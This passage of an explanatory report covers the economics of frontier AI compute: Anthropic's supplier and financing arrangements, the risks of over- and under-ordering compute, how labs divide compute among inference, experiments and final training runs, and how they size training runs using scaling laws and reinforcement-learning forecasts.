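Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy and distribute its models, and build models that compete with them. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learn about its operations to compete with it, according to Forlini. The temptation to put their own needs first is greatest when chips are scarce, which is also when Anthropic would find it hardest to switch suppliers. Anthropic reduces this risk by using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so no single supplier controls all of its capacity.

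The suppliers have less formal power over Anthropic than the size of their shareholdings might suggest. Google can own at most 14.99% of the company and Amazon at most 12%, although each can waive its own cap. Strategic business partners are also the main holders of Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Anthropic's suppliers also invest in it. Under agreements from spring 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares and offered up to $20 billion more, while Amazon bought about $5 billion and offered up to $15 billion more. If Anthropic drew all of this money, Google's investment would equal about a quarter of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, and Amazon's would equal 18% of the minimum payments to Amazon. The rest has to come from customers or other investors.

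The conditions on the extra money matter more than the amounts. Amazon releases its $15 billion $5 billion at a time, as Anthropic reaches targets for compute capacity. Google's offer depends partly on revenue targets, and Google can defer payment if Anthropic misses them. Weak sales could therefore cut off Google's money just when Anthropic needed help making its minimum payments to Google.

Broadcom's financing is expensive. Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion for its chip rent, at 9% interest that it can add to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, each dollar of rent that Anthropic put off for five years would cost it $1.54.

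### The cost of a wrong forecast

A hypothetical lab with $10 billion in annual revenue has to order compute now for use in two years. Each dollar of revenue takes 50 cents of compute, close to Anthropic's 55 cents. The lab thinks its revenue could grow fivefold or tenfold, and it can order enough compute for either. The table shows what it would have left each year after paying for compute, in billions of dollars.

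| | Demand grows fivefold, to $50 billion | Demand grows tenfold, to $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Orders $25 billion of compute | 25 | 25 |
| Orders $50 billion of compute | 0 | 50 |

If the lab orders compute for tenfold growth but demand grows only fivefold, it spends all of its $50 billion in revenue on compute and has nothing left for salaries or other expenses. Ordering for fivefold growth would have left it with $25 billion. If it orders for fivefold growth but demand grows tenfold, it can serve only half of its potential customers and has $25 billion left after paying for compute, instead of $50 billion.

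Both mistakes cost $25 billion a year, but only because compute takes exactly half of revenue. If compute costs *c* dollars per dollar of revenue, then for every dollar by which the forecast is wrong:

cost of ordering too much = *c*

cost of ordering too little = 1 − *c*

At Anthropic's 55 cents, ordering too much is slightly worse than ordering too little. A lab that only wanted to maximize average profit would keep adding capacity until the chance of selling the last unit fell to *c*, or 55%. It would therefore order for about the 45th percentile of its growth forecast.

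Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a much more cautious policy. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, he said that a shortage of compute could send customers to competitors, while too many commitments could leave the company without enough revenue to pay for them. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic therefore planned around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile. By the rule above, that makes sense only if a dollar of excess capacity does about nine times as much harm as a dollar of missing capacity.

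A ratio like that could be justified because ordering too much can bankrupt a lab, while ordering too little slows its growth. In the example, the lab that ordered too little still makes $25 billion, while the one that ordered too much can't pay its staff and may have years left on its contracts. Anthropic's customers can also leave far more easily than Anthropic can get out of its compute contracts. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back with little or no notice. According to Kahn, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June 2026. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which passes some of the risk on to them.

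Labs also have good reasons to buy more compute. The example assumes that excess chips are useless, but a lab can use them for research or rent them out. It also assumes that a shortage costs only one year's sales, although customers who leave may not come back. Anthropic argued in its September draft that future demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". A company with enormous commitments would be expected to tell investors this, but Anthropic's results that year support it. Its third-quarter revenue was 12 times as high as a year earlier. Because it had planned for low growth to protect itself from a collapse in demand, expensive short-term rentals made up about half of its compute bill that quarter.

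Anthropic's current commitments rest on a less cautious forecast, at least in absolute terms. The $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 averages about $106 billion a year. To keep compute at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need average annual sales of about $193 billion, 2.8 times its third-quarter pace. That increase is modest compared with its recent growth, but Anthropic expects growth to slow, and any new contracts would increase the sales it needs.

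### Correcting the order afterwards

A lab that has ordered too little compute can rent more, even from a direct competitor. Anthropic's first deal with SpaceX, in May 2026, covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, according to *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That comes to about $5.27 per chip-hour, more than twice the March rate for one-year H100 contracts. The price is higher partly because Colossus 2 has newer chips.

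IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports that SpaceX told investors its compute deal with Anthropic would let it earn money from idle capacity. SpaceX also wanted to be able to take the chips back. In May, Musk described the arrangement as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side, and wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's" (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026). A short contract protects Anthropic if demand falls, but it lets a rival withdraw a large part of Anthropic's compute within three months.

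By October the two companies had more than doubled the monthly payment and moved the first date for giving notice from about August 2026 to January and March 2027. But in November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting from SpaceX in mid-2027, Musk said SpaceX would gladly take the chips back but expected the opposite. Two weeks later, news broke that Anthropic was giving up the H200s. Yet The Information also reported that Anthropic had taken over excess capacity bought by SpaceX's AI unit (Faisal, 2026, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*). Both reports could be true if Anthropic is replacing older chips with newer or cheaper ones.

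A lab that has ordered too much compute can try to sublet it. On 3 December The Information reported that some AI developers were quietly doing so, mostly with chips that would otherwise sit idle between training runs. Faisal's summary mentions one well-known startup that was reselling compute even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month. Brokers expected others to follow. This is thin evidence of a general surplus, because it comes from a few brokers who didn't name the sellers and who earn money when more companies trade. A month earlier, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that startups that run models for other companies were finding it harder to get enough capacity, and that some had started buying their own chips. Some companies seem to have too many chips while others have too few, and long contracts make it slow to move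 chips between them.

How much a lab loses by ordering too much compute depends on the rent it can get for the excess. According to Faisal's account of The Information's reporting, rents on some multi-year contracts fell by 30% to 40% within a few weeks in the autumn. If the lab in the example rented out $25 billion of unneeded compute at that discount, it would recover $15 to $17.5 billion a year and lose $7.5 to $10 billion. That would make over-ordering much less dangerous than Amodei's policy implies. But a lab is most likely to have spare compute when demand for AI is weak across the industry, and it would then be competing with other sellers for few tenants.

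## How is a lab's compute divided among customers, experiments and final training runs?

OpenAI spent less on the final training runs that produce its released models than on serving customers or on experiments and other development work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, about $1.8 billion of it on inference and $5 billion on development. Final training runs accounted for only about $480 million, or 9.6%, of the development spending.

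### Development and inference

The OpenAI totals come from documents seen by journalists. The company gave these documents to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year are forecasts. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, which OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and counted $2 billion for research compute. If it meant three years, development cost $6 billion and the share for final training runs falls to 8%. The inference figure leaves out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

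In 2025, OpenAI's spending was much closer to an even split. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts OpenAI's inference costs at $8.4 billion, or 52% of its $16.3 billion compute bill. OpenAI told investors that these costs rose fourfold that year, according to a report by The Information that appears in Newswav's *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030*. Epoch AI, in an analysis of GPT-5's profitability, assumes that only about 40% of OpenAI's compute goes to inference, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of an even split.

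For Anthropic, Epoch AI used press reports of $4.1 billion in training costs in 2025 and a gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. Those revenue and margin figures imply a cost of sales of $2.7 billion, which would be the cost of inference if sales had no other costs. The same analysis covers two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

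| Company | Period | Development | Inference | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About $7.9 billion | $8.4 billion | 48% |
| OpenAI | 2026, forecast | About $36 billion | $14.1 billion | 72% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third | Over 50% |
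| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The 2026 forecast that inference will take 28% of OpenAI's compute spending comes from dividing Sacra's figure for projected inference costs by the company's planned $50 billion compute bill. The two figures may date from different months, and OpenAI's sales grew quickly over the summer, so the share could well be higher. But inference would have to cost almost twice the projected amount to reach half of the bill.

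Anthropic's prospectus is the best evidence for 2026. Downing reports that most of the compute bill for the first half of the year went to research and development, and that serving customers took an estimated one-third or less. Serving customers therefore cost under $3 billion, or at most about 18 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with 60 cents in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. The drop is so large that it probably reflects a difference in what the two figures count as well as a real improvement. Anthropic's $9.9 billion bill for the third quarter is harder to interpret because it covers more than serving customers and Sacra doesn't break it down.

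A company's reported research and development spending doesn't show how much it spent on compute for development. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show about $19 billion of research and development spending, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). That is more than OpenAI's entire compute bill for the year, so it must include a lot of other spending, such as pay.

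### Estimating the cost of final training runs

One model, GPT-4.5, accounts for most of the $480 million that OpenAI spent on final training runs. Epoch AI thinks the run took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With the geometric mean of each range, the cost is:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The lowest and highest values give estimates of $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even at the higher estimate, OpenAI's final training runs would have taken only about a quarter of its development spending, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on an accurate estimate for GPT-4.5.

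For the other models, Epoch AI had to estimate FLOP first. It used ranges of 1e25 to 5e25 for GPT-4o and 1e24 to 1e26 for the video model Sora Turbo. For reasoning models such as o1, it assumed that the extra training used 1% to 30% as much compute as training the underlying model.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, extended the comparison to MiniMax and Z.ai. They took each company's spending on development compute from its listing documents: $141 million for MiniMax from October 2024 to September 2025, and $216 million for Z.ai from July 2024 to June 2025. Since a lab pays for development months before it releases a model, they matched this spending to models released in a period of the same length that began one quarter later.

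They then took the training FLOP of each model, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The peak speed is 9.89e14 FLOP per second, which is the figure for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run of 1e24 FLOP at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour would take 1.1 million chip-hours and cost $2.2 million. The cost would be $1.2 million with the highest utilisation and lowest price, and $5.6 million with the lowest utilisation and highest price.

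Finally, they ran 50,000 simulations with different values for utilisation, price and any FLOP figures the companies hadn't disclosed. Each simulation used the same utilisation and price for all the models. This is cautious because, with separate values for each model, an overestimate for one would often cancel an underestimate for another, and the final range would look too narrow.

The median estimate of final training runs' share of development spending was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. All three companies spent most of their development compute on other work, although OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times as large as either of the others.

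The figure for MiniMax is the weakest because it depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, with a median of $18 million. They consider this reasonable because the Hailuo models brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, the share for final training runs falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is too low, because the calculation removes the cost of training the video models but still counts the experiments behind them in the total.

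MiniMax's total is also in doubt. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the last quarter of 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, but Epoch AI's other analysis gives $142 million for those nine months alone. If the second figure is right, the $141 million total is too low and the 22.6% share is too high. Z.ai's share could also be too high, because its $216 million covers only rented compute, not the company's own hardware.

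These percentages are shares of spending, and shares of FLOP would differ. In experiments, chips often sit idle between runs or while researchers fix errors, whereas labs work hard to keep chips busy during a final training run. If OpenAI's final training runs had 35% utilisation and the rest of its development compute had 15%, the final runs would account for 20% of development FLOP, about twice their share of spending.

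Evidence on Anthropic's final training runs is more recent but less complete. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and some far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning. 1e26 FLOP costs about $260 million in the middle of Denain and Wu's ranges for pretraining. Ten runs of that size would cost $2.6 billion, or 14% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026.

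That isn't an upper limit, since "most" leaves out some models, probably the most expensive ones. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) thinks Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, used more than 1e26 FLOP. The price per FLOP would also be higher for any run with a lot of reinforcement learning.

### What the rest pays for

Much of the remaining money goes to testing changes to the model's design, data and training method on smaller models before the lab commits to a large run. Researchers can compare the results by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss also helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic has a Science of Scaling team for this work. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* says the team aims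 to reduce uncertainty before the company uses the compute.

A single trial is cheap, but a lab runs many of them. OpenAI's other $4.5 billion would have paid for more than 1,000 trials at 1% of GPT-4.5's estimated cost each, or only 11 at the full cost. A few large experiments or failed runs can therefore use as much compute as hundreds of small ones.

Labs also use development compute to generate synthetic data, running existing models to produce material for training new ones. Definitions differ on whether this is part of the final training run. Denain and Wu count only the pretraining and later training of the released model. The European Commission's broader count includes generating data, which would give final training runs a larger share.

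Some models reach customers long after they are trained, or never. Anthropic's published loss curve includes three internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, on a combined measure of capability. If Anthropic releases one of the three, its training will then count as a final training run. Any estimate of how a lab divided its compute in a single year therefore depends on which models the lab has released by the time of the estimate.

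AI systems now do part of the research, which also takes compute. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only one week, and it overlaps with the other categories because an AI agent may run the same small trials as a human researcher.

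### Can followers skip the experiments?

If a lab uses nine-tenths of its development compute to find out what works, a competitor that already knew what works could in principle build the same model with a tenth of the compute. According to Denain and Wu, a competitor can learn this by reading published papers, picking up rumours, studying how a rival's model behaves, or training on that model's outputs (distillation). Even knowing that something is possible helps a company decide what to research.

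A company that adopts an idea another lab has published almost certainly saves some compute, because it doesn't have to repeat the original search, though it still has to check that the idea works with its own model and data. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required has doubled every year. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress in capabilities to better algorithms, which suggests that a follower who obtained them could also save a lot of compute on the final training run.

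If followers save compute by skipping most experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their development compute. MiniMax fits this prediction, spending about $3.40 on other development for every dollar of final training, while OpenAI spent $9.40. Anthropic has also said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. But Z.ai spent about $7.10, much closer to OpenAI, even though its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which is weak evidence that it also learned from other labs' models.

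Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. It may support the claim even less than they suggest, because MiniMax's share is about the same as Z.ai's when the video models are excluded.

The ratio is also a poor measure of what followers save. A company that copies a rival's methods may spend the savings on new experiments, which would leave its ratio unchanged. In absolute terms, MiniMax spent 3% as much on development as OpenAI and Z.ai spent 4%, but they were building less capable models at a later date. A better test would compare how much each company spent to reach the same capability, which requires spending figures for individual models. It is reasonable to believe that followers avoid part of the cost of exploration, but the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai don't show that they avoid most of it.

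### Why training and inference might cost similar amounts

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* begins with a rough calculation suggesting that OpenAI used similar amounts of compute for training and inference, although there is no obvious reason why a lab should. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Leading models at the time were trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and each training token takes about three times as much compute as an inference token. Training one model therefore took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens.

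The proposed explanation is that a lab can often substitute training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. It can train a small model on more data, so that each answer takes less compute, or it can have a weaker model write many answers and pick the best. As a rule of thumb, a lab that uses ten times as much training compute needs about a tenth as much inference compute for the same quality.

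Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it uses ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much for inference, it uses 10 units for each. Its total falls from 101 units to 20, and its customers notice no difference. Similarly, a lab that uses nearly all its compute for training can reduce its total by using less for training and more for inference.

In general, suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^*b* lets the lab divide inference compute by 10^*a*. At the cheapest split, a small further increase in training costs exactly as much as it saves on inference:

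*b* × training = *a* × inference

training share = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If using ten times as much compute for training cuts the compute needed for inference to a hundredth, training should take two-thirds of the total. A lab with 300 units would use 200 for training and 100 for inference. If it started from 150 each, it could raise training by 26% and cut inference by 37%, lowering the total to 283 with no loss of quality. The same change starting from 200 and 100 would raise the total to 315.

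The split between training and inference doesn't change much with the exchange rate between them. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites evidence that ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining. With those numbers, the formula gives training between 50% and 68% of the total. Either one would use more than ten times as much compute as the other only if the exchange rate were far outside the cited range.

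Epoch AI's argument assumes that the lab knows future demand and can move chips freely between training and inference. But labs have to guess demand years ahead, as Anthropic's contracts show. Epoch AI also ignores that inference puts more strain on memory and that compute used later is usually cheaper. The most serious risk is that a lab uses up every known way of making inference cheaper, in which case inference could still dominate its costs.

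A growing lab also trains its models for the customers it expects to have, so comparing its development spending with this year's inference spending may be misleading. That would help explain why Z.ai spent 20 times as much on development as on inference. Customers can also run many of Z.ai's published models on their own chips, and that compute doesn't appear in Z.ai's accounts.

The apparent match with the real figures may also be misleading, because the theory compares inference with the cost of training the model that customers use, while the roughly even split at OpenAI in 2025 counts all development as training. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost only about a quarter as much as inference. That is within a factor of ten, so it doesn't contradict the argument, but it is well outside the 50% to 68% range. A fuller theory would treat experiments as a third input, since they too can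 make a model better or cheaper to run.

### The effect of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to separate from inference because it consists mostly of inference. Ord distinguishes inference during deployment, which is used to respond to customers, from inference during training, which produces material for improving the model. The chips do much the same work in both cases, but companies record the first as a cost of serving customers and the second as a development cost. The inference figures in the table therefore understate how much of a lab's compute goes to running models.

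According to Ord, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it developed Grok 4. OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1, an earlier reasoning model.

A FLOP of reinforcement learning costs more than a FLOP of pretraining because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu give two ranges for its utilisation, 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. Compared with the middle of their range for pretraining, a FLOP of reinforcement learning would cost 2.3 times as much under the first range and about 7 times as much under the second. If those figures applied to Grok 4, reinforcement learning would have accounted for 70% to 88% of its training cost. As reinforcement learning's share of training grows, the utilisation assumed for it could soon affect estimates of final training costs more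 than the price of a chip-hour does.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the theory of balance, which treats training as a way to reduce the compute needed for inference. Reinforcement learning often teaches a model to reason at length before it answers, so each answer takes more compute. A lab can reverse some of this increase by training a smaller model to give the same answers with less reasoning. More training can therefore either raise or lower the amount of inference customers need, depending on how the lab uses reinforcement learning.

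## How does a lab decide how large a training run should be?

A lab starts with the compute it can spare for one run. It then chooses how many parameters the model should have, how much data to use, how long to train and how much compute to keep for reinforcement learning. These choices depend on one another. To compare combinations of them, labs first train small models and fit formulas, called scaling laws, to the results. The formulas predict what a large run would achieve.

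Contracts signed years earlier largely determine how many chips a lab has, and serving customers and running experiments use most of them. A run of 2.7e26 FLOP, the earlier example of what 100,000 H100s would deliver in 90 days, would be large even in 2026. Most of that year's Claude models used less than 1e26 FLOP, including, according to 机器之心, models that advanced the frontier.

### Parameters and tokens

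The rule of thumb for pretraining compute is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A budget of 2.7e26 FLOP therefore fixes only the product of N and D, at 4.5e25. The lab could train a model with 1.5 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, or one with 150 billion parameters on 300 trillion tokens.

Early scaling laws favoured very large models with little data. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of data and fitted this formula to the results:

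loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that remains however good the model is, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the added loss from having too few parameters and too little data. The best split of a fixed compute budget balances the two, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that this takes about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested the result with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same compute.

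With D = 20N, the compute formula becomes C = 120N², so:

N = √(2.7e26 / 120) = 1.5 trillion parameters

D = 20 × 1.5 trillion = 30 trillion tokens

This is the best model the lab can train on its budget if only training compute matters. But each token the model processes for a customer takes about 2N FLOP, so a smaller model is cheaper to serve. If the lab halves the parameters and doubles the training tokens, training takes the same compute and serving each token takes half as much.

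The formula also gives the drop in quality. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found errors in the published constants in 2024 and refitted them, with α at about 0.35 and β at about 0.37. With the refitted constants, the loss rises from 1.870 to 1.872. The last column of the table shows how much compute a run at 20 tokens per parameter would need to reach the same loss, as a share of the full budget.

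| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | FLOP per served token | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion | 30 trillion | 20 | 3 trillion | 100% |
| 750 billion | 60 trillion | 80 | 1.5 trillion | 80% |
| 375 billion | 120 trillion | 320 | 750 billion | 47% |
| 150 billion | 300 trillion | 2,000 | 300 billion | 16% |

The first halving of the model's size is worthwhile because it gives up the equivalent of a fifth of the training compute and saves half of the serving compute. Each later halving gives up more. These figures are rough, because the largest models used to fit the formula had only about 16 billion parameters.

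A lab can avoid losing quality by training the smaller model for longer. By the same formula, the 750-billion-parameter model would need about 83 trillion tokens to match the original, which would take 3.75e26 FLOP, or 1.05e26 more. The smaller model saves 1.5e12 FLOP per served token, so it would make up for the extra training compute after about 70 trillion served tokens. Meta's employees alone were using 60 trillion tokens a month, so a popular model would reach that total quickly.

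Labs go much further than one halving. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts frontier models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, which would be the last row of the table. It attributes this to the cost of inference, both for customers and within reinforcement learning. According to a review of the evidence cited by Epoch AI, training beyond the Chinchilla ratio can cut inference compute by a factor of about 5 at most, which takes about 16 times as much training compute.

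### Sparse models

The calculation so far assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, but most recent large models are sparse, meaning they use only some of them. In the most common design, called a mixture of experts, parts of the network are divided into many blocks, and each token passes through only a few. The compute for training and serving depends on the active parameters, the ones each token uses, while the memory the model needs depends on the total.

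A lab therefore has to choose both how large the model is and how much text to train it on. To spend 2.7e26 FLOP on a model with 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2.6, a lab would need 1.4 quadrillion tokens, far more text than anyone has, so it would have to activate more parameters per token or make the run smaller.

Extra inactive parameters usually improve a model while adding few FLOP, but the chips that serve the model have to hold all of its parameters in memory. At two bytes each, 1.5 trillion parameters take up 3 terabytes. A server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes of memory, while a rack of 72 GB200s has about 13. The largest sensible model therefore depends partly on which machines the lab will have when it releases the model.

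The figure of 20 tokens per parameter came from dense models. For a sparse model, it gives very different results depending on whether the lab counts total or active parameters, so the lab has to fit a new scaling law for its own design, with the two counts as separate variables.

### Scarce data

Smaller models need more data, and good data is limited. If a lab has only 30 trillion tokens of good text, it can reach the 60 trillion needed for the 750-billion-parameter model by repeating the text, adding poorer text or generating synthetic data, but none of these is as good as fresh text of the same quality. A lab short of data therefore has a reason to choose a larger model, even though it costs more to serve.

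Better data can also reduce the compute a run needs. Patel and Han measured this by combining the best public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the best public datasets of each year. They trained models on these combinations with up to 1e19 FLOP, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different data. At 1e19 FLOP, six years of better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better methods had cut it by a factor of 3.7.

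The experiment used about a 27-millionth of the compute in the 2.7e26 FLOP example, so its results may not carry over. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit a lot from careful filtering, while large ones can also learn from lower-quality text. Strict filtering can hurt a large model if it leaves so little text that the lab has to repeat it dozens of times. Patel and Han also argue that the main value of better methods has been to make large runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and a comparison at 1e19 FLOP can't measure that benefit.

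### Predicting a large run from small ones

Before a lab commits hundreds of millions of dollars to a plan, it trains a series of smaller models by the same method, each with several times as much compute as the last. It plots their losses against compute, fits a curve and extends it to the planned size.

The loss here is the average surprise per token, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The surprise is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of one half gives 0.69 and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39.

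Loss is easier to forecast than test scores because it falls smoothly. Two small models may both fail every question on a hard math test, but the better one will still have a measurably lower loss. The team that trained GPT-4.5 used loss instead of task benchmarks as its main measure, according to Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking training runs. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it had predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

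A ladder of runs at a ten-thousandth, a thousandth and a hundredth of the example budget would cost about 1.1% as much as the final run, or $4.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. Total spending on ladders is higher because a lab builds one for each design it is seriously considering.

Small errors in the fitted curve grow as a lab extends it to larger runs. In the refitted formula, the reducible loss falls in proportion to about C^−0.18, where C is training compute. If a lab gets that exponent wrong by 0.01 and extends the curve 100-fold, its estimate of the reducible loss will be off by almost 5%, and it would need about 30% more compute to make up the difference. With a 10,000-fold extension, it would need nearly 70% more. This is a good reason to include at least one fairly large run in the ladder.

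Some methods also work better at large scale than at small scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 1e20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 1e25. A lab that tested only at 1e20 might not bother with it. Training at several sizes lets the lab see whether the advantage is growing, but a method that does nothing until 1e25 would still look useless in every smaller run.

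A pretraining ladder can't show how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning. It also can't show whether the full run will be stable, because instability often appears only at full size.

### Stopping and restarting

During the run, engineers compare the actual loss with the forecast, and even a tiny difference can matter. In the example above, a loss 0.002 higher than planned was equivalent to wasting a fifth of the training compute, or about $86 million at $2 per chip-hour.

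If the loss jumps, the team usually returns to an earlier checkpoint. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, had about 20 such spikes during training. Each time, the team restarted from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data. The same batches didn't cause a spike when the team trained on them from a different checkpoint, so the data alone wasn't the cause. On the example cluster, each day of lost work costs $4.8 million.

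A slow drift above the forecast is harder to deal with, because the cause may be a bug, bad data or an error in the forecast itself. The lab then has to decide whether to use the remaining compute to finish the current run or to start a new one. The money already spent shouldn't affect that decision. If a bug halfway through the run has done permanent damage, the second half still costs $215 million, and spending that on a new run might produce a better model.

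How easily a lab can change the length of a run depends on how the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, changes during training. Many runs lower this rate gradually over a planned number of tokens, and some of the improvement comes only near the end, so stopping such a run halfway gives a worse model than a run planned at half the length. Other runs keep the rate constant until a short final phase, which lets the lab decide much later when to finish.

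### How much compute to keep for reinforcement learning

How to divide compute between pretraining and post-training, which is all the training that follows, was a minor question until 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until then used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models appeared around September 2024. With these methods, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and it required about a hundredth as much additional compute.

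A lab should move compute to whichever stage gains more from the next dollar, so it made sense to expand reinforcement learning first. That advantage can't last long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of the pretraining budget to 100% in eight months, after which tripling it would cost as much as tripling pretraining.

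To plan beyond that point, labs need a way to predict the returns. In October 2025 Khatri, Madaan and colleagues published *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 chip-hours. Pretraining loss has no obvious ceiling to aim for, but the share of problems a model solves can't exceed 100% and often levels off well below it. They therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

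pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^s)

The midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *s* sets the curve's steepness. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the midpoint after 10,000 chip-hours, with *s* equal to 1. It would score 40% after 10,000 chip-hours, 52% after 40,000 and 56% after 90,000. The last 50,000 chip-hours would add only four percentage points, so the lab might do better to stop and improve the method or the tasks.

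Khatri, Madaan and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it accurately predicted the results at 100,000 chip-hours. They also found that some training choices raise the ceiling, while others only change how quickly the model approaches it. A method that is ahead in a short run can therefore fall behind in a long one.

These forecasts are an advance, but they reach much less far than those for pretraining. The curve predicted results at 2 times the compute it was fitted on, compared with 10,000 times for GPT-4. The ceiling also applies only to one starting model and one kind of problem, so a lab can't use it to predict results on a new set of tasks.

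### How long to train

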